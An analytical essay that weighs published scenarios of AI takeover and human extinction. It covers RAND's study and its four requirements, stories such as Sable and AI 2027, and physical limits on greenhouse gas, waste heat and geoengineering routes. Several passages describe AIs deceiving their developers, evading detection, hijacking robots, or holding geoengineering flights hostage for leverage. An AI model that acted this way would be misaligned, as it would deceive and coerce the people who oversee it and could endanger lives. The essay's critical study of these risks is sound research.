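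*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose power even if no AI seeks it. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers have earned around 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that if AI does the work, companies and states can prosper without looking after anyone, and those that keep humans involved will lose out to competitors.

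In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which is how people come to starve in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest societies in history relied on people and eventually broke down if they failed to support them. The same dependence would restrain Heninger's AI, but here it restrains governments and companies.

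Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios offer little real resistance as disaster approaches. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements against AI. He is right about Kasirzadeh's example, in which there is little organised opposition before the blackout. The objection is less fair to Kulveit's team, who ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

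Resistance might not make the world safer, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. But resistance seems especially likely when the threat is hunger. People can easily miss that they are losing influence over the economy, but they notice when they can't afford bread, and in most countries they could still vote or strike then. The famine Critch and Tsimerman describe could happen only if people lost that power before food ran short.

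### How much a story can prove

A scenario can show that someone can describe a route from start to finish without an obvious contradiction, which answers the claim that nobody can say how AI would kill people. It can also expose gaps. The *AI 2027* team ran tabletop exercises and found that having to be concrete gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation.

Describing a route in detail doesn't make it likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1%. Yet added detail often makes a story feel more believable. In *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario isn't a prediction and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you have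 Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an unusually slow version of events partly because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers.

Their defence is that many paths lead to the same ending, so the ending can be likely even if no single path is. This works in principle. If a hundred stories each had a 0.1% chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of one coming true would be 10%. But nobody has counted the paths or estimated their chances, and the published ones share steps. In all three takeover stories, a company keeps running an AI that is deceiving it, and later an engineered disease spreads too fast for anyone to stop. Better monitoring or safer laboratories would make all three less likely. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a similar point about Sable, arguing that every obstacle it faces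 is also a chance for people to stop it.

The agreement between the stories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. They may all have chosen disease because it is the likeliest method, or because they had talked to one another. Clymer, who was 22 and had not studied biology seriously since school, claims no expertise in disease and says his guesses are probably wildly off.

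Alexander objects in particular to Sable becoming much cleverer when it runs on more processors at once. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds this ability without justification so that a safe-looking AI can turn dangerous overnight. He prefers *AI 2027*, which he worked on, because people in it hand over the economy for ordinary commercial reasons. A 40-minute video retelling by AI in Context suggests that Sable's story can work without the ability, although the video's makers had decided on the ending in advance. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that they replaced the single giant mind with many separate copies that reason in ordinary text, as current models do.

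Kraus finds the rest of the world in the Sable story implausibly passive. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, nobody suspects AI of causing the plague, and there is no meaningful regulation, even though Sable is clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He notes that AI companies already have to comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act. The story's setting is therefore out of date, though it is unclear whether such laws would stop an AI like Sable.

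### Losing to a stronger player

Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about their plot mainly with a comparison to chess. Stockfish, a chess program, is stronger than any human. You can't predict its moves, but predicting that you will lose is "an easy call", they write in a passage quoted by SuperSummary. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they divide predictions into hard calls, such as how an AI would win, and easy calls, such as whether it would. They consider it an easy call that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself and think faster.

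This argument is partly right. Being unable to see how a stronger opponent would beat you is not evidence that you are safe, and it would be unreasonable to demand the exact method before taking precautions.

Confidence that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is harder to justify than confidence that Stockfish would win at chess. People know Stockfish wins because it has played a huge number of games, but no superintelligence has yet fought humanity. Chess players also start with equal pieces. A beginner with a large enough head start could beat Stockfish, and humanity starts with the armies, the power stations and the ability to switch off computers. Clymer describes his fictional AI, U3, as "up a queen" by the time it planned its attack, because it had already taken over its maker's data centres. The chess comparison can't show that an AI would get that far.

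An AI also has less complete information about the world than a chess engine has about the board. Stockfish has the position of every piece and can calculate the consequences of a move before making it, whereas U3 has to wait days for experiments to finish, and its plan for a nuclear war fails because officials grow suspicious. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would use simulations and learn more from each experiment. Kraus agrees that this could greatly speed up its research, but doubts that it would make inventions such as microscopic self-copying factories easy.

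Humanity might also have advanced AI on its side. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, retells the end of *AI 2027* with defenders who have it too, and thinks the biological attack would then be far from certain to succeed. Kokotajlo answered in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending people never learn how to make any AI loyal to them, so the defenders would have no such help. The comparison with a lone human facing Stockfish is fair if he is right, but not if people can make even some capable systems loyal, so the dispute is about how well people can control AI.

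A lost game of chess also ends in only one way, but a lost conflict with an AI could end in extinction, in Clymer's glass domes, or in a comfortable life without any say over the future. Even fully accepting the comparison gives no reason to expect a famine rather than a plague, or either rather than a peaceful surrender.

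## RAND's test of whether AI could cause extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to accept that a superintelligence would win even if nobody can say how. Three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tried to work out how. Their May 2025 paper, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether an AI could use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate to kill every human being.

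Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. The team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers, so it looked for ways AI could cause extinction instead. It started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". The researchers thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have.

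One convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis, but failed scenarios can't prove it, however many there are, because the next one might work. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since a scenario can be very worrying without being conclusive.

The team chose its three technologies because people commonly see them as threats to human existence. It did not examine blackouts, crop failures or the robot armies seen in films as separate methods, so the study has no direct findings on robot armies or most indirect routes.

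RAND's standard was also unusually strict, because only the death of every person counted. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, cites much lower thresholds for a "global catastrophe". One is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another is the death of 10% of the world's population, now about 820 million people.

The researchers asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, and didn't assess whether it would try. This is a sensible way to study the barriers an AI would face, just as an engineer can calculate whether a dam would survive a certain flood without predicting the weather. But it means the study doesn't estimate how likely extinction is.

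### Nuclear war and disease

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer and his colleagues supposed that an AI somehow launched them all, and concluded that some people would probably still survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly, because people live so far apart, or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with fallout. Even in the worst case, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

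The comparison with the meteor is less conclusive than the other two points. Less ash than killed the dinosaurs might still wipe out a species that depends on farming, but some small mammals survived that disaster without greenhouses or stored food. The finding is only that some people would survive, which is consistent with a famine that kills billions.

RAND had reached the same view in a 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks, when it judged that nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction. Moon was on the nuclear team for that assessment and Lathrop was on the AI team, according to its staff list (RAND, 2024), so the later finding is hardly independent confirmation of the earlier one.

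The 2025 study considers three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Clymer's fictional AI tries deception and fails. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding is about extinction and doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war.

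The researchers were less sure about disease. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

people alive. Vermeer gives the figure as more than 800,000, and says that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. Each extra nine is harder to achieve, because the people still alive are increasingly those whom the disease has trouble reaching.

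But if the 820,000 survivors were spread evenly across the world's population, a city of a million would have a hundred people left and most villages would have none. Many survivors might never find enough other people to farm or have children with. The RAND report acknowledges that a population large enough to recover could still die out, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

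Vermeer thinks engineered disease could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw the threat, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team could neither determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. It added that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone.

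The researchers considered only the mass release of powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, though they were unclear about what AI would contribute to it. They called this a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. Vermeer's public summary, that it would be very hard for AI to wipe out humanity, is accurate but easy to read as more reassuring than the researchers' findings.

### Four things the AI would need

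RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things. The table gives RAND's reason for each and addresses whether the AI would also need it to cause a mass famine or a long blackout, a question outside RAND's study.

| What the AI would need | Why extinction requires it, according to RAND | Would a famine or blackout require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None of the three methods could kill everyone by accident | No, an error or a side effect could be enough |
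| Control over key physical systems | The threat comes from these systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Yes, either directly or through people |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | It would need help, and time before anyone stopped it | Perhaps not, if the damage was quick or looked like normal business |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | It would have to act against survivors after society had collapsed | No, the damage could continue after the AI had stopped |

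An AI could fall well short of RAND's requirements and still cause a terrible disaster. The grain-trading system in the hypothetical food crisis, for example, was not trying to kill anyone and could not have run for a month without its human technicians.

RAND's reason for the last requirement, that the AI can survive without human maintainers, differs from Heninger's. He argued that an AI with long-term goals would not want to kill the people who keep it running. RAND argues that an AI that killed them could not go on to kill everyone else, because it would lose power while isolated groups were still alive. This applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. The argument is weaker for harm that needs no further action by the AI, and the conditions that The Sociable lists for the greenhouse-gas scenario do not include survival without maintainers.

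The claim that extinction could not happen by accident deserves more caution because RAND tested only three methods, all of which resemble attacks. It did not test anything like Critch and Tsimerman's farmland famine, which has no attacker. Vermeer does accept that someone might unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements.

Whether people would have time to respond depends largely on how long the AI could hide its actions. Vermeer writes that it would have to hide them long enough to succeed, which assumes that people who noticed could still interfere. Large-scale manufacturing and reaching remote communities both take time, which gives people more chances to notice. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He instead recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving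 pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety.

Having time to respond helps only if people have an effective response, and Vermeer has since become more pessimistic about that. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) considers three emergency measures against a hostile AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a global internet shutdown; and specialised AI programs built to fight the hostile one. According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which summarises a Vox article, Vermeer said that we are unprepared for such an emergency.

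Two of those measures would harm systems people depend on. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable an AI's computers could also disable the electricity grid, and shutting down the internet would disrupt food deliveries, which now rely heavily on it. Better preparation could make such desperate choices less likely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, urges governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and to design systems to be secure from the start.

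### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, answered the study a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. In its view, the researchers were trying to predict how something much smarter than they are would think and act.

This is the chess argument again. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory could have begun by naming a method RAND had missed, which its article doesn't do. Part of RAND's case, that people in remote places would be hard to reach, also holds for any method.

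The Observatory's other objection is stronger. Those who seize power, it says, seldom do so by killing everyone they want to rule. In 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The share killed was

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%,

which the Observatory rounds to 0.01%. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. Extinction would take 8.2 billion deaths.

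The bombing of Rotterdam supports the general point much better than the number. The raid came on the fifth day of the invasion of the Netherlands, when German troops already held much of the country and more cities were under threat. An AI without armed machines would have no troops to follow up its first attack. Britain, where no German army had landed, kept fighting even though German bombing in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 of its about 47 million people, more than six times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam.

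The Dutch defeat was temporary. The government carried on from London, and Allied armies had freed the whole country by May 1945. An AI that wanted lasting control of the world would have to subdue every major power, so that no outsider could reverse the result.

An AI without an army might come closest to occupying a country by controlling its electricity or water. But engineers might be able to disconnect the computers and run the equipment by hand, which is easier than expelling an army.

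The Observatory also thinks an AI could win control by manipulating the media until people no longer wanted to resist, or by stealing money and hiring whomever it needed. It admits that all this is speculative and that calculations can do little to settle it. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and at any speed, and adds in the comments that the AI might have billions of years.

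If so, an AI would not have to meet all four of RAND's requirements at the start. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide, and could order people to build the robots that would later replace them. It would still need a reason to kill everyone. It would also have to manage without human maintainers, but it could learn to do so after taking power. The two AI systems in Critch and Tsimerman's fifth story follow much the same course.

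The reader also defends RAND's choice of question, pointing out that the researchers deliberately limited themselves to extinction and were not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. That seems fair. Their findings on this narrower question give good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone at once, mainly because isolated people would survive. If a disease that kills 99.99% of people leaves hundreds of thousands alive, a famine or blackout would very probably leave many more, because it would affect some places far less than others. RAND did not test that comparison, but it follows from the same facts about where people live.

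The Observatory does agree with RAND that capability is the right subject. In its view, an AI able to take control would be dangerous whether its harmful aims were its own or came from a person.

### What has aged since 2025

RAND said in 2025 that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Sites such as RentAHuman have since made human help easier to get, but hiring people for odd jobs is very different from assembling a workforce that could run a chemical plant. The AI would still need robots for the last part of an extinction plan, because by then the people it had hired would be dead or hunted themselves.

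The Observatory suspected that such robots might not be far off. Within four months, Vermeer and Lathrop wrote something similar. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) calls it plausible that a generally capable robot controlled by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) could appear in the near future. It warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

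Their count includes driverless cars, drones and household robots. Many of these could hurt people, but hardly any could mend a power station. Robots that could attack people, as in films, are therefore arriving sooner than the ones an AI would need to outlive us. RAND's assumption that capable robots are scarce has weakened much more than its assumption that AI needs human maintainers.

The same paper raises a problem for recovery after a large attack by hijacked robots. People would stop trusting the machines, and if robots had already taken over most repair work, there might be too few trained humans to restore damaged infrastructure. Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots over general ones where possible, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest allowing software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations.

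RAND has since paid more attention to infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as senior American security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controls water and power systems as well as robots and drones. Because the exercise assumes this control, it can test how officials might respond but not whether an AI could gain it.

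Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report judged the AI systems of early 2026 incapable of causing a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities are close to RAND's requirements. By September, however, Axios could also cite agents that had acted autonomously and maliciously, and models have kept improving since then, so the Safety Report's judgement may soon be out of date.

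RAND has also done work closer to the question its critics thought it had missed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model he built with Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They add AI systems to groups that have the power to decide something, and track how the numbers of humans and AIs in those groups change.

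They identify three ways people could lose influence. Automation could remove humans from decisions, AIs could in effect become voting members of the group, or an AI could choose which options the humans see. Boudreaux finds the last the most subtle, because people don't miss an option they have never heard of. None of these requires anyone to die, so even the Rotterdam figure overstates the deaths needed for control.

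Suppose an AI draws up three import plans every year for a food ministry to choose from. The officials vote freely, but none of them sees a fourth plan that would have filled the public granaries. Boudreaux suggests checking how often people overrule an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision it handles. He also explains why such a loss of control could become permanent. The AIs might not give power back, and removing them from so many institutions would be costly. People might also no longer have the skills to take over; after twenty years, the ministry might not employ anyone who could draw up an import plan.

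## Calculations about the atmosphere and climate

RAND's main reason for doubting that an AI could kill everyone was that some people would always be out of reach. Damage to the atmosphere could reach even people on a remote island, because they share the air and the sun with everyone else. Claims about such damage are also easier to check than most claims about AI. Scientists know how much oxygen the air holds and how much heat the planet sheds, so simple arithmetic can often show whether a proposed disaster is possible. The four proposals considered here are potent greenhouse gases, the loss of oxygen, waste heat from a giant machine economy, and the loss of sunlight.

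### A few hundred million tonnes of gas

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI sped it up, because people would find somewhere to live, at the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases are much more potent greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people. The article doesn't include the calculation or the resulting temperature, so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

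The comparison with plastic shows that people can make chemicals on this scale, but it took them decades to build the plastics industry. A closer comparison is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely in insulating foam. It destroys ozone and also traps heat. World production peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. If "a few hundred megatons" means 300 million tonnes, an industry of that size would need

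300,000,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 860 years

to make it. To finish in ten years, an AI would need an industry about 86 times as large. Legal production today is tiny by comparison. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned nearly all CFC production from 2010, and countries have since reported making less than 500 tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

Somebody seems to have broken that ban. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence from air measurements at 12 remote sites around the world. A factsheet by NOAA (2018), the American agency that runs the sites, explains the discovery. Scientists had expected the concentration of CFC-11 to fall faster each year, as old foam had less gas left to leak, but from 2013 it fell more slowly. Between 2015 and 2017 it dropped by 1.1 parts per trillion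 a year, less than half the expected 2.5.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, and most industry is in the north. Polluted air reaching Hawaii began to carry extra CFC-11, mixed with other chemicals in a way that suggested a source in eastern Asia. Foam in old buildings could have explained the change only if it had started leaking twice as fast all over the world. The team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it. Emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year above their earlier average, give or take 5,000. Matt Rigby, one of the team, gives a figure of about 10,000 tonnes in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. By 2019, a year after the announcement, emissions had fallen again.

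An AI that made 30 million tonnes of gas a year would be running an operation about 2,300 times larger than the one these scientists detected, which would make it much harder to hide. But the team published its finding five years after the decline first slowed, and five years could be long enough to do a lot of damage. The team also measured gas that had already escaped, whereas in RAND's scenario, as The Sociable describes it, the AI quietly builds up a stockpile and releases it later. Even so, if only a thousandth of a 300-million-tonne stockpile leaked, that would be 300,000 tonnes, more than twenty times the extra CFC-11 that the team noticed in a year. The factories would also need raw materials, electricity, lorries and staff, and the people who supplied these might ask questions.

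RAND thinks this could not happen by accident, because nobody could release so much gas without deliberately hiding it from people who would object. This seems right while people can still enforce treaties, but less convincing if they can't. The companies that made CFCs in the 1980s didn't mean to damage the ozone layer, and an unregulated machine economy could also cause harm unintentionally, though it would have to be enormous to release enough gas.

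The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI already in control need not hurry. If so, the size of the industry matters less. Spread over a thousand years, 300 million tonnes is only 300,000 tonnes a year, less than the CFC-11 industry made at its peak. A small industry could therefore be enough, as long as the gas stayed in the atmosphere long enough. But the AI would have to control the world first, because otherwise people would have a thousand years to stop it.

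Of RAND's three methods, this one needs robots least. Human workers could run the factories without knowing what the gas was for, and once the gas was in the air, nobody would have to hunt down survivors. An 86-fold expansion within ten years would be harder to do without robots, because somebody would have to build all the plants.

### Forty thousand years of oxygen

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen among the things people need to live and machines don't. In one of its stories, a machine economy gradually uses them up. It is reasonable to worry about farmland and water, but not about oxygen.

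Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, by a research group that has measured oxygen in the air since 1989, gives the numbers. The atmosphere holds about 3.706 × 10^19 moles of oxygen. (A mole is a fixed number of molecules, and a mole of oxygen weighs 32 grams.) Burning fossil fuels used 9.17 × 10^14 moles in 2005. At that rate, the oxygen would last

3.706 × 10^19 ÷ 9.17 × 10^14 ≈ 40,000 years.

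People burn more fuel now than in 2005, but even at a rate a third higher than that year's, the oxygen would last about 30,000 years. The measured loss is slower than fuel use alone would suggest because the world's plants have been growing faster than they decay. Between 1992 and 2009, the air lost about 19 of every million oxygen molecules each year. At that pace, the supply would last more than 50,000 years.

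The Scripps group says that burning all the world's fossil fuel reserves would remove only a few per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen, over many centuries. Everything people had burned by 2005 removed about 0.1%. Losing 3% would make breathing at sea level about as hard as it now is at an altitude of 250 metres.

A faster economy would not change this. At a hundred times the 2005 rate, the oxygen would last about 400 years by the same division, but the machines would have burned all the fuel long before then, and the carbon dioxide would have done severe damage. Killing the world's plants wouldn't suffocate people either. Plants make oxygen, but animals, microbes and the plants themselves use up nearly all of it. If photosynthesis stopped, people would run out of food while the air was still breathable.

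An AI therefore could not suffocate humanity by burning fuel, with or without robots. It would have to remove oxygen from the air by some other process, on a scale far beyond any existing industry. People would notice quickly, because the Scripps instruments can already track a loss of 0.0019% a year.

### How much waste heat Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so an economy that grew for long enough could warm the planet directly, even if it released no greenhouse gases. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how long a technological civilisation could keep growing before its own heat made its planet uninhabitable. They focus mainly on life on other worlds but use Earth as their example.

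The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 2.05 × 10^13 watts. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the heat from this energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases added by people trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

For small changes, the warming is roughly

ΔT ≈ P ÷ (A × λ)

where P is the added power, A is Earth's area and λ is the climate feedback parameter. This is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that Earth sends into space for each degree it warms. If λ is large, the planet gets rid of heat easily and warms less. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that removing 2.5 watts per square metre would cool the planet by 2°C, which implies that λ is about 1.25. The power needed for 1°C of warming is then

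1.25 × 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 6.4 × 10^14 watts,

or 31 times present energy use. That is about five doublings.

Balbi and Lingam use a formula that also works for large changes:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − a) × S))^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, a is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight in space (1,360 watts per square metre). The formula includes a power of a quarter because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. By this formula, 1°C of warming takes 82 times present energy use, rather than 31 times.

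The difference arises mostly because the longer formula leaves out feedbacks, in which warming causes further warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula probably underestimates warming. When they compared it with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

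The calculations use three thresholds for lethal warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to collapse the world's biodiversity. Warming of 12°C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals, and at about 42°C of warming the planet would start to lose its water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) adds a fourth threshold, the "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat brings the average surface temperature to 100°C. Putting these thresholds into the two formulas gives the following multiples of present energy use.

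| Warming | Effect | With λ = 1.25 | With Balbi and Lingam's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | Somewhat less than the warming people have already caused | 31 times (5 doublings) | 82 times (6.4 doublings) |
| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 190 times (7.5 doublings) | 510 times (9 doublings) |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people | 370 times (8.5 doublings) | 1,050 times (10 doublings) |
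| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water | Too large for this formula | 4,300 times (12 doublings) |
| 85°C | Average surface temperature of 100°C | Too large for this formula | 10,700 times (13.4 doublings) |

The boiling oceans in the Sable story belong in the last row. No known law of physics prevents the oceans from boiling, but large parts of the Earth would become uninhabitable several doublings earlier.

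Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and ten doublings take 350 years. A fully automated economy might grow much faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government records of what industries buy from one another, and finds that such an economy would double its physical output roughly every year. If energy use kept pace, ten doublings would take ten years. Cutting waste heat to a tenth through better efficiency would offset only a little over three doublings, or just over three years of growth.

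The formulas give the temperature that Earth would eventually reach. The oceans take years or decades to warm, so in an economy that doubled every year, warming would lag behind the production of waste heat. Temperature would therefore be a poor warning, because by the time waste heat had warmed the planet by 1°C, the machines might already be producing enough to warm it by several degrees more.

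People would have plenty of other warnings, since nobody could overlook an economy that used 31 times as much energy as today's. It is harder to say whether they would stop it. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with a physicist who also arrives at yearly doubling, includes the argument that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. A country that limited its growth to protect the climate could soon be much weaker than its rivals.

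The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Sunlight that falls on a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only because it is darker than the ground it covers. Balbi and Lingam estimate that even a perfectly black panel adds less than a third as much heat as a nuclear reactor supplying the same power. If such panels covered all of Earth's land, about 29% of its surface, they would warm the planet by roughly 9°C. But they would also cover every farm, so people would starve before the heat could kill them, as happens in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

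Fossil fuels could not supply hundreds of times today's energy use for long, and their carbon dioxide would be a bigger problem than their heat. Lethal waste heat would therefore require something like nuclear fusion on a vast scale, or equipment in space that sends extra sunlight to Earth.

Of the four proposals, waste heat is the clearest example of a disaster that could happen purely as an unintended side effect, but it can't happen without robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker might produce twice as much, organisations might run three times as well, and twice as many people might do manual work. Ten times today's energy use would add 0.4 watts per square metre and warm the planet by about 0.3°C. Growth beyond that would require an enormous number of machines doing the work themselves,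 though they need not be armed and most might never come near a person.

### Shade from machines in space

Solar panels on the ground take light from the plants beneath them. Equipment in space could take it from the whole planet. Yudkowsky considers an extreme version in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he replies to people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI surrounding the sun with collectors, in what is known as a Dyson shell. Seen from the sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so its share of the sun's light is

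πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or less than half a billionth. Leaving a gap for Earth would cost the AI only that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. The sum means nothing to Arnault, but he still won't send it to you.

He is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few resources. But even a very weak reason would then be enough, and plenty of rich people give far more than half a billionth of their wealth to strangers. Clymer's U3 spares its survivors for much the same reason. Whether a real AI would care even that much about people depends on its aims, which can't be worked out from physics.

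A much smaller structure could also do harm. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so blocking 1% of it would remove 2.4 watts, enough to cool the planet by about 2°C if λ is 1.25. To block that much, collectors would have to cover at least 1.3 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France, and stay between Earth and the sun. An AI might put them there to gather energy, without considering the effect on people. Only robots could build them, and astronomers could watch the construction from the start.

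Soot from burning cities could darken the sky within weeks and would not require a space industry, so researchers who study food supplies have paid it a lot of attention.

### Cooling that stops suddenly

Governments might one day use geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the Earth system to limit climate change or its effects. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) treats it as a matter of global security as well as climate policy. The most relevant method here is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would put tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* estimates that 20 million tonnes of material would cool the planet by 2°C. The particles gradually sink, so somebody would have to replace them every year.

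If the injections stopped, the hidden warming would come back quickly, which scientists call termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a study of how the risk might affect financial markets, explains that the particles disappear within one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The world has recently been warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so if 2°C returned within ten years, farmers would face about eighty years' worth of warming.

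The damage from stopping a solar geoengineering programme depends on how much warming it has been offsetting. In the model in *The Geoengineering Put*, stopping a young programme does little harm because little warming would return. The model also assumes that nobody restarts a programme after it fails. This is pessimistic, because the particles take a year or more to clear and any country with suitable aircraft could resume the programme in that time.

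Papers differ on what counts as a sudden stop. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates a programme that winds down over five years and calls this a rapid stop. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) says operators should be able to phase out the cooling over "years to a decade" to avoid a shock. Five years falls within that range, so a programme could meet the requirement and still end faster than is safe.

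Suppose that by 2060 a group of countries has spent decades masking 2°C of warming with particles sprayed from aircraft, and an AI system schedules the flights. The system could stop the flights, or threaten to stop them unless people met its demands. A software error could also stop them. The AI would not have to build anything, because people would already have supplied the aircraft and particles and caused the warming. It would not need robots either, although it might have to keep human pilots from flying without its instructions. Everyone would know within days that the flights had stopped.

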